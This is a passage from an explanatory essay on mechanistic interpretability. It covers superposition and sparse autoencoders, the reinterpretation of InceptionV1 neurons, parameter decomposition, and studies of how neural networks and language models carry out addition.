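f = ReLU(W_e a + b_e) and â = W_d f + b_d

and training minimizes |a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction â, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero, with λ setting the balance. The columns of W_d are the candidate directions, and researchers label each one by the inputs that activate it.

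Because the list is longer than the vector, infinitely many combinations add up to the same a, and sparsity singles one out. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) use a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If the features are sparse enough and their directions do not overlap too much, an exact recovery method returns the original features, though possibly in a different order or with flipped signs. A trained autoencoder only approximates such a method.

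Longon and colleagues also used the theory to predict that two networks differing only in their random starting weights would learn the same features but mix them differently across neurons, so that their neurons would match badly and their features would match well. In toy models with 64 features, nearly all neurons had a best match below 0.5 in the other network. Replacing the neurons with autoencoder entries improved the match sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons, though not for those with 8, which may have learned different features. The team then trained pairs of real image networks in two designs. The same replacement improved the match in the deep layers of both designs but worsened it in a middle layer of one, ResNet50.

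This is a good test because the prediction came before the result, but it cannot show that superposition is the cause. Two networks would also mix their features differently if each layer had fewer features than neurons and the features pointed in directions that did not line up with the neurons. An autoencoder would improve the match in that case too.

Neurons can also look polysemantic when a network has enough of them to represent each feature separately. For example, a network can multiply two quantities by using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4 and approximating each square with a few neurons. One of these neurons will respond whenever x or y is large. Someone who varied x and y separately would conclude that the neuron had two functions, although its only function is to help approximate a square.

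The autoencoders also leave out part of what the network uses. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when the reconstruction replaces the original activations at one layer of a language model, the model usually predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate applies to the autoencoders of 2024 and depends on extrapolating a scaling curve. Still, it shows how a reconstruction can look close to the original and yet lose much of what training achieved, because the last small reductions in a language model's loss take the most computing power.

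### Features that need more than one direction

Superposition also assumes that each feature is a single direction, but some features need more than one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that language models represent the days of the week as a ring, and the months as another. The models use these rings to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes many more curved shapes, including curves for years in history and, in image models, surfaces on which colours vary by hue, saturation and lightness.

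The seven days form a ring in a plane, arranged in calendar order with Sunday between Saturday and Monday, and the arithmetic works only because of that order. The pentagon in the toy model described above looks similar, but its features are independent, so if they are equally important, swapping any two corners leaves the loss unchanged. Elhage and colleagues did find that correlations affect the layout in toy models. When some features tend to occur together, training places them perpendicular to each other or, if there is no room for that, side by side. Even so, a theory that treats the days as seven separate directions leaves out their order, so it does not explain how a model can calculate with it.

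*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents different evidence against the assumption that features are directions. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, for example to make its writing more formal. If features are directions, a longer vector should produce more of the same feature, and the sum of two vectors should produce both features. But Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when scaled to four different lengths. He also found pairs of vectors where each vector steers well for one task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

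Neither result fits the simple theory, and both come from common language models rather than toy ones. But Hewitt optimized his vectors to have these properties, so the results prove only that a network can respond to a direction in a highly nonlinear way, not how often this happens with the activations that ordinary text produces. Hewitt also acknowledges that networks have a surprising amount of linear structure.

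### Sharkey's argument that the approach is in crisis

By mid-2025 such problems had accumulated. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) describes them using Thomas Kuhn's philosophy of science. Kuhn argued that a field works within a shared framework until enough unsolved anomalies force it to look for another. In Sharkey's history, researchers studied single neurons until about 2021, polysemantic neurons caused a crisis, and sparse autoencoders ended it. He thinks the autoencoders have now led to another crisis.

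Sharkey's most basic complaint is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. He also objects that an entry often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, so "mathematics" might become "algebra" and "geometry", and there is no natural size at which to stop. An entry can also fail to activate where it should, because a more specific entry has taken over some of its cases. Small dictionaries miss features, and even the entries of large ones can be broken down further. Sharkey adds that the theory does not explain the geometry of features, that researchers use contradictory methods to handle features spread over several layers or heads, and that attempts to use the entries for practical tasks have had mixed results.

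Splitting may be the most serious of these problems for a theory of basic units. A sparse autoencoder scores better when it uses fewer active entries, and a dictionary can reduce that number by giving every common combination its own entry, even if the network represents the combination as two parts. Sharkey concludes that sparsity is not really what a decomposition should optimize, though he describes recent work within the approach as real progress. A researcher who accepts his conclusion has to look for the units elsewhere. Cammarata went back to the neurons, while Sharkey and his colleagues turned to the weights.

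### InceptionV1 reread

Much of the original case for superposition came from InceptionV1. In *Zoom In* (2020), Cammarata, Olah and colleagues presented a circuit in which a car neuron seemed to feed into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car across the dog neurons, so that no single neuron represented it any longer but later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata has since withdrawn the example because, he says, no later neuron uses that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with the required form, so the most famous evidence for superposition in a real network was a single example.

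*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao Yunyi, 2026), a Chinese press account of Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons once thought to detect dogs detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides, such as dogs or cars seen from the front. The signal then continues to circuits that recognise cars and others that recognise dogs.

A better-known neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata found that it detects a V shape common to both. Gao adds that a fox's pointed face, a burst of flame and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels lower its activation.

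The older tools partly explain the mistake. To see what a neuron detects, researchers used an algorithm that adjusted an image's pixels to maximize the neuron's activation. InceptionV1's training data included many pictures of dogs and cats, so the algorithm tended to add fur and whiskers whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team kept the search closer to the activations that real photographs produce. They also examined what makes a neuron most negative, because many explanations can fit a neuron that responds to cats and cars, but few of them also predict that round objects will have the opposite effect.

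Cammarata reinterprets old examples, but he also has evidence from a new experiment. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. He now finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He attributes the earlier result to the original design, which made the late layers "overflow", and to weak tools that made the overflow look worse.

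He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds. This pattern is harder to explain by superposition than any single neuron is, because a network short of room should combine unrelated features, and the small networks combined related ones. However, he judged legibility himself, and the last layer is a favourable place to look. In the original network, that layer had 1,024 channels for sorting images into about 1,000 classes, so it had little shortage of room. The new reading also doesn't fit every part of the original network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons in its early layers into more specific features. It also reports curve detectors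 for orientations that no single neuron covered, which suggests that some features in those layers are directions spread over several neurons.

### How a neuron might acquire several jobs

Cammarata attributes most of the neurons that still look mixed to recursive generalization. Gao illustrates this with a neuron that at first detects yellow rapeseed flowers. It might then start responding to other yellow things, to round things, and to whatever appears in fields of flowers, such as a dog, and eventually to broccoli. Each step is small, but rapeseed and broccoli look unrelated to someone who sees only the finished neuron. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, they were expanding in this way to things close to what they already detected.

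Superposition and recursive generalization make opposite predictions about which things share a neuron. Interference does harm only when two features are active together, so superposition predicts that neurons will combine features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. Recursive generalization predicts that neurons will combine things that resemble each other or appear in the same contexts. But almost any two things can be connected with enough intermediate steps, and someone who already knows the endpoints will easily find a path between them. A convincing test would therefore need a control. For example, raters could compare the real sequences with sequences that combine steps from different neurons, without knowing which are which. If they found the false sequences nearly as natural, the observed growth would be weak evidence for recursive generalization.

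*DUNE* contains a neuron that would be a hard case. It comes from the last layer of DINOv2, an image model, and responds strongly to dogs, violins and oceans. The method takes the inputs that activate a neuron most and computes, for each, how much every neuron in the layer before contributed:

c = w ⊙ q

Here w is the neuron's list of incoming weights, q is the list of activations in the previous layer, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The method then sorts these contribution lists into clusters. If dogs and oceans activate the neuron through different earlier neurons, their lists fall into different clusters. Each cluster becomes a subunit with its own share of the incoming weights. The shares add up to the original weights, so the subunits together reproduce the neuron's input exactly, which sparse autoencoders cannot do.

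Because the method uses only the strongest activations, one cannot dismiss the mixture as a weak side effect. It also compares what causes the activations rather than how the inputs look, so it could settle arguments about whether those inputs share a hidden similarity. If the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars detects V shapes, both should activate it through largely the same earlier neurons. If it combines two unrelated detectors, the contributions of earlier neurons should fall into two clusters. Several clusters would not necessarily refute recursive generalization, though, since a neuron that grew a new branch may have new incoming connections for it. Tigges and colleagues sort circuits in a similar way but still count the neuron as the unit as long as its roles are few and describable. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to call a neuron with three roles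 one unit or three.

### Dividing the weights

*DUNE*'s subunits are pieces of the weights, and parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to a whole network. Braun, Bushnaq, Sharkey and colleagues introduced a first version in 2025. The method assumes that a network uses only some of its machinery on any one input. If some weights store the fact that the sky is blue, removing them should not affect how the network processes a sentence about tax law. A good decomposition would divide the weights into such removable parts, which the method's proponents call mechanisms. Sharkey would then define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

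The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use on a small language model. It writes every weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, and a remainder:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece maps an input x to U_c (V_c · x). It measures how much of the direction V_c the input contains and writes that amount along the direction U_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle find mechanisms that act on overlapping features. Training pushes the remainder Δ towards zero.

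Bushnaq and colleagues want the parts to have four properties:

- They add up to the network's actual weights.
- On any one input, as few of them as possible matter.
- The ones that matter are enough to produce the output, whichever of the others one removes.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

To find out which pieces matter, they train a second network that gives every piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. At 0 the piece should be removable without any effect, and at 1 it should be indispensable. The training objective includes the sum of |g|^p over all pieces and tokens, for some positive power p, which keeps the number of important pieces small. At the same time, the model's output has to stay the same when the matrix changes to

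W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, with each m_c anywhere between g_c and 1

The method's immediate predecessor, stochastic parameter decomposition, picked the multipliers m at random. VPD instead searches for the combination that changes the output most, which is necessary because errors can cancel. Suppose one piece writes +5 along some direction and another writes −5. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem unimportant, yet removing either one alone would change the output. A decomposition that ignored them would match the network's output but misrepresent how the network produces it. *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the team's announcement, reports that this adversarial search seemed quite important for identifying which parts the output depended on.

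In toy networks with known mechanisms, parameter decomposition has recovered some that do not match any single neuron, head or layer, some that act on features in superposition, and some that need several dimensions. An earlier version also found the induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy task. VPD's main advance is that it decomposes a complete language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the entries of transcoders, which are dictionaries that approximate what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing its activations, and they showed less feature splitting. The method also divided attention layers into parts that span several heads, which autoencoders have struggled to do. Bushnaq and colleagues then changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing the relevant weights by hand.

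The announcement, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) also carried, calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". That is still a forecast, because the Qwen3-32B model in Cammarata's audit has nearly 500 times as many parameters as the model the approach was tested on. A deeper uncertainty is whether large networks have distinct mechanisms at all. Bushnaq and colleagues admit in a footnote that one must first accept philosophically that they do. Optimizing the objective will always produce some set of pieces, just as training an autoencoder will always produce some dictionary, so getting pieces does not by itself show that the network has distinct mechanisms.

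### Is this a new theory or the old one in new words?

Adam Shai, replying to Sharkey's essay, doubted that parameter decomposition was so different. He took Sharkey's paragraphs, replaced "parameter" with "activation", and got an argument for "Activation Decomposition" that read about as well. He suggested that most researchers who call features the fundamental units already mean representations that affect the computation, which is why they test them with interventions. Sharkey answered that he had never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm. He had designed it to solve the anomalies of the existing paradigm, so the two were bound to be similar, but he expected parameter decomposition to make ideas such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

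Shai is right that a change of vocabulary would achieve little, but decomposing weights also adds a constraint. The parts have to add up to the trained network's fixed weights, whereas a dictionary of activations can always grow by adding narrower entries. Sharkey argues that this constraint should prevent splitting and rule out missing mechanisms, since anything the method fails to separate must still be somewhere in the sum. VPD's reduced splitting is some evidence that he is right, though only in one small model.

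The limit also makes it possible to compare parameter decomposition with the theory that neurons are the units. A neuron's incoming weights are one row of a matrix, and a matrix that is zero outside a single row already has the form U Vᵀ, so the method can return neurons if they are the best parts. Linsefors, who worked on VPD, reports that it found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons, and takes this as evidence against superposition there. The result would be surprising if MLPs performed many more computations than they have neurons. But the number could be low because training failed to separate some mechanisms, and the result comes from a model with only four layers.

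### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Cammarata's experiment with network size is the easiest to extend. One could train language models of many widths on the same text and examine how what their neurons respond to changes as capacity runs out. Superposition in the neurons predicts that they will respond to more combinations of things that rarely occur together, while recursive generalization predicts that they will respond to broader categories, as in the small image networks. The models would all have to be near full capacity, because otherwise superposition makes no prediction. inneratom-ai's finding that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token doesn't distinguish between the theories, since both allow neurons to specialise as capacity increases.

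Comparing networks trained from different random starts would also help. If neurons are natural units, two such networks should develop mostly the same ones, apart from some of the offshoots. Longon and colleagues found that autoencoder entries matched better than neurons in deep image layers, which is some evidence against neurons. But they used standard networks, and Cammarata attributes much of the disorder in late layers to poor design. Repeating the comparison on his retrained InceptionV1 would test whether poor design explains the result. The researchers would also need to train autoencoders on networks with random weights, because autoencoders can find describable entries there that training did not produce.

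Tigges and colleagues say it would have counted against their view if individual neurons rarely had identifiable roles and only groups, directions or curved surfaces made sense. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found behind the choice of words after "an" look like such a group, because removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Parameter decomposition allows a mechanism to span several layers, so on that model it should return the six neurons' weights as a single part. If it returned six separate parts, the neuron would look like the better unit even in this case. If it returned parts that cut across neurons, and those parts performed better under adversarial removal, both neurons and groups of whole neurons would look like the wrong division.

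The weekday ring would test the theories in the residual stream, where neurons can't be the units. Sharkey expects the arrangement of features to follow from the mechanisms that later act on them. If so, a decomposition should find one mechanism that rotates the ring. That mechanism would work for every starting day, even if an experimenter shifted all seven days by the same angle. If the units are separate directions, the model would need something closer to a table of days and answers, and removing the entry for Monday should not affect the arithmetic for Thursday.

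## Can the algorithm a network has learned be written down?

The weekday ring raises the question of how a network calculates with what it represents. This is easiest to study in arithmetic, because an experimenter can run every problem of a given kind and plot what each neuron does on all of them. Researchers can write down nearly the whole method one tiny network uses to add. For large language models, they have several descriptions of how the models add, and these look quite different from one another.

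### Adding modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible problems. The network first memorized these and only much later learned to solve the rest. Nanda and colleagues then worked out its method from the weights.

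The method treats numbers as angles. The network places each number a on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. This network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and MLP layers multiply the stored values to get the angle of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

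sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A sum of 113 is a whole number of turns, so the circle takes care of the "modulo" part by itself. Finally, the output weights score every candidate answer c by adding up the five frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

Take 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14 every step of one is 44.6 degrees, so 50 sits at 70.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees once full turns are removed. The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2 degrees, and 17 sits at 38.2 degrees. If all five frequencies count equally, three of the candidates score as follows:

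| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |

With frequency 14 alone, 25 would score almost as high as the right answer, and a little noise could make 25 score higher. The other frequencies widen the gap between the two scores.

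The evidence for this account is unusually strong. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85 percent of the variation in the activation. Replacing those activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 percent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores damaged performance, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent. The loss was already tiny, but the drop shows that what the formula leaves out was slightly harmful to the network. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

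### The clock and the pizza

Similar networks can learn different methods for modular addition, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight. The networks with ordinary attention used the method just described, which they call the clock. Those with constant attention also arranged the numbers on circles, but then added them by a different method.

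The pizza method uses the midpoint between two numbers on a circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 2, 11 + 3 and 9 + 5 all come to 2 o'clock, and the midpoints of these three pairs all lie on the line that runs from 1 through the centre to 7. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Since a midpoint may lie on either side of the centre, the network has to treat opposite directions as the same. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The clock method, which adds the angles, needs true multiplication, which is harder for such neurons.

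The method has a weakness. The pair 10 and 4 also adds up to 2 o'clock, but these numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The two formulas for the score show the difference:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock and pizza formulas both give the right answer the highest score, but the pizza's scores shrink as the two numbers being added approach opposite sides of the circle. This difference makes it possible to tell the methods apart even in networks that answer every problem correctly. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent. The network solved only 32.8 percent of problems with one circle but 91.4 percent with three, because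 numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

They also moved from constant to ordinary attention in small steps, and the networks switched from pizza to clock fairly abruptly. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched, and some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms. Most of the networks in these experiments fit neither description. By a strict test, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks had circular representations, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and how those networks add remains largely unexplained.

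A correct and detailed explanation of one network may not apply to another that learned the same task from the same training data and also scores perfectly. In Marr's terms, the clock and the pizza are different algorithms for computing the same function. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm that covers the different solutions, but a more abstract description gives less detail about what any particular network does. Zhong and colleagues suggest instead mapping the conditions under which each algorithm appears.

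### Helices and heuristics in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and ordinary sums do not wrap around at 113. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, nevertheless found circles in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the vector for a number a with the formula

helix(a) = C × (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

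where C is a matrix of fitted coefficients. The list in brackets has nine entries: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. Period 10 gives the last digit and period 2 gives odd or even, while the number itself and period 100 give the rough size. As a grows, the vector goes around the circles while it advances along a line, which makes a kind of helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position, the middle MLPs combine them into helix(a + b), and later MLPs read off the answer. To test the first part, they gave GPT-J, one of the three models, a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in the nine-entry helix fit for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real vector and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. The fit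 therefore keeps most of what the model uses for addition. It did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and a simple equation, so number vectors probably contain more than a helix. They also could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had the same gap in their account of the toy network.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They examined single neurons and found simple rules. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama 3 8B raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number. No single rule picks out 158, but the small contributions of many neurons together do. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude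 that the models neither memorize the answers nor use a robust algorithm.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. A program assigned 91 percent of the most important neurons to types of rule that the researchers had defined after looking at examples. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and lowered it less on other problems. The model made mistakes because the applicable rules gave the right answer too little support, sometimes because a neuron failed to activate on a problem that fitted its pattern. A shortage of applicable rules was not the cause, since slightly more of them applied to the problems it got wrong.

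### How to build an attribution graph

Both groups chose arithmetic in advance and looked for its parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a more general method, developed at Anthropic, that starts from any prompt and draws a diagram of the steps leading to the next token. It works as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a large dictionary of features that imitates the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards accurate imitation with few active features.
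2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. For the chosen prompt, record the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation, and add it back as an error term. Fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The replacement model now gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
4. Draw an arrow from every active feature s to every later feature t that it affects, with strength A = aₛ × w, where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection. With attention fixed, the arrows that enter a feature add up to its total input.
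5. Delete the features and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.
6. Label the remaining features and group related ones by hand.
7. Suppress a group in the original model, and check whether the other groups and the output change as the diagram predicts.

The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 3, so the match is not evidence for the diagram. Without them, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer research network gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. In the graph, an error term has arrows going out but none coming in, and nobody can interpret it. For one disguised request for malicious code, error terms accounted for nearly everything at the disguised words, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

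Even an accurate imitation may use a different mechanism from the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside an imitation and the original model. The effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew with every further layer. The experiments in step 7 are therefore important because they are run on the original model.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also omits the matching step that induction heads perform. When a model completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier in the text. Anthropic has since extended the method to trace which pairs of features make a head attend to a position.

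In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the original method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They report that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and each captures only a small part of what the model does on the prompt.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

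For "36+59=", the graph has two main paths. One handles rough sizes, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other handles last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for 6 and 9 acts like an entry in a table of one-digit sums, and the transcoder needs such entries for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up its inputs and activates if the total is above a threshold. Suppose one feature detected every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers, so that it activated for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The combined input for these two problems is the same as for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four numbers. The feature would therefore also activate for 1 + 3, 2 + 4 or both. An intermediate layer of features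 for particular combinations avoids this problem.

The experiments mostly agree with the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the path for rough size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the first result's match with 9 + 9 may be partly luck.

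When someone asked the model how it had got 95, it gave the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before, but not the school method. The model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and this skill is separate from its ability to add.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does without the replacement model and traces circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It finds neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, much like the transcoder features in Claude, and others for whether the sum is odd or even. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so this approach avoids the errors of an imperfect imitation. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders clearly better than neurons, but their comparison set all weak activations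 to zero. The similar results for addition suggest that the digit features are not merely a product of the transcoder.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of addition in a language model. To answer a question such as "what month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than using the more obvious method of rotating its ring of months by six steps.

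They showed this with interchange interventions, which replace part of a model's internal state on one input with the same part from another input. When they moved the part that holds the sum from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 (or, oddly, 114). They also tested questions about months that the model gets wrong, such as twenty months after October. In 63 percent of these interventions, the model had computed the right sum (30 in this example) and made its mistake when converting the sum back to a month.

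The model does the addition largely in the MLP of layer 18. A ring for the answer does not appear reliably at the last position until layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum. A researcher who knew only the shape of the representation would have guessed the wrong algorithm. At least in this model, the result also counts against the idea, raised in connection with parameter decomposition, that a single mechanism rotates the weekday ring.

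Addition in layer 18 depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer. Switching them off lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86 percent. The 28 fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 5 each write an arrow, and the arrows add up to one that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The other groups do the same for their own periods. Two neurons handle whether the answer is odd or even. Without them, some of the probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

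Feucht and colleagues also hypothesize how these neurons might carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In problems about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through the first of their two weighted sums and the other number through the second. Multiplying the two sums gives the kind of product that the cosine identity requires. In plain addition, the neurons read both numbers through both sums, which makes the step harder to follow. Feucht and colleagues do not explain how the model turns 14 into February.

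### Do the accounts conflict?

The accounts give very different answers about how much of a model takes part in addition:

| Account | Model | Neurons | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 in one layer (0.2 percent) | They write to the directions that hold the sum |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 4,587 (1 percent of the model) | Estimated effect on the answer |
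| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 200 in each of 16 layers (1.5 percent) | Effect on the answer |
| *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) | Llama 3 8B | 60.3 percent of each relevant layer | Activations distinguish digits |

The last of these describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. Its figure is so high because a neuron's activation can vary with a digit even if the answer hardly depends on that neuron. At the other extreme, the 28 neurons are enough only for layer 18, with every other layer left intact. The figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

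All the accounts agree that the models work out several partial facts about the sum in parallel, such as its rough size and its last digit, and combine them at the end. None of the groups found the models using the carrying method taught in school. Much of the remaining difference between the accounts comes from whether they describe single neurons or the whole layer. A neuron that activates whenever the sum ends in 5 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but it is also part of a circle with period 10 that appears across the layer. The 28 neurons fit both descriptions, because each has a simple pattern and their combined outputs give the right remainder. "Bag" is therefore a misleading word for that layer, since the rules are parts of an orderly system.

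But some of the disagreement is about facts. Ameisen and colleagues found important features in Claude for numbers that start with certain digits, and periodic functions describe these features poorly. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that helix(a + b) explains less in Llama-3.1-8B than in their other two models. So a purely trigonometric account is incomplete. Calling the method an algorithm is reasonable if the word allows for approximate steps, but less so if it implies a procedure that works for numbers of any length, because none of these studies shows one.

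### From one behaviour to many

A theory would have to cover much more than addition, but it helps that models reuse their parts. All the neurons that Feucht and colleagues selected for months and weekdays are also among the 28 they selected for plain addition. In Claude, the feature for "6 plus 9" also activates in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* began around 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model uses the feature to predict that year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. An explanation of one part therefore also applies to tasks that researchers weren't studying when they found it. But the researchers do not know how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition, or how it determines which numbers to add.

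Researchers also need a way to find mechanisms without choosing the task first. Shilov and colleagues took a step in this direction by searching for neuron communities. They found a group of eight neurons for addition in layers 18 and 19 of the same Llama model. In one of the group's prompts, about 43 active cases, the model continues "40 at the border and" with "three". Without the eight neurons, it continues with "four". To check their scoring method, Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by importance on arithmetic prompts. The top 40 included 61 to 93 percent of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found by other means. Addition was a favourable test, though, because it uses few neurons and has known right answers.

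An attribution graph describes only one prompt, so even thousands of graphs would not give a general account. Ameisen and colleagues instead tried to read the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. This worked well for addition. Features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8", for example, both feed features for numbers ending in 5. Elsewhere, most of the connections made little sense. Millions of features share one residual stream, so many have large weights between them even though they are never active together. Keeping only the connections between features that are often active together removes much of this interference, but it also hides cases where one feature matters because it keeps another inactive.

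Even a complete map of this kind would not explain why the model has these mechanisms and not others. In the toy task, nothing favours frequency 14 over frequency 15, because 113 is prime and renumbering the inputs turns any frequency into any other. Language models, by contrast, use periods of 2, 5 and 10, even for questions about months, where 12 would seem more natural. The obvious explanation is the training text, in which people write numbers in base ten.

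## Can the structure of the data predict what forms inside a network?

If the training text explains why language models add with periods of 2, 5 and 10, then someone who knew the text well enough might predict what forms inside a network before measuring it. In most of the accounts so far, researchers measured a network first and explained the result afterwards. Advance predictions are more convincing, because almost any shape has some plausible explanation in hindsight. The theories meant to make such predictions all assume that a trained network reflects the structure of its data, but they start from different properties of the data.

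### Tracking a hidden process

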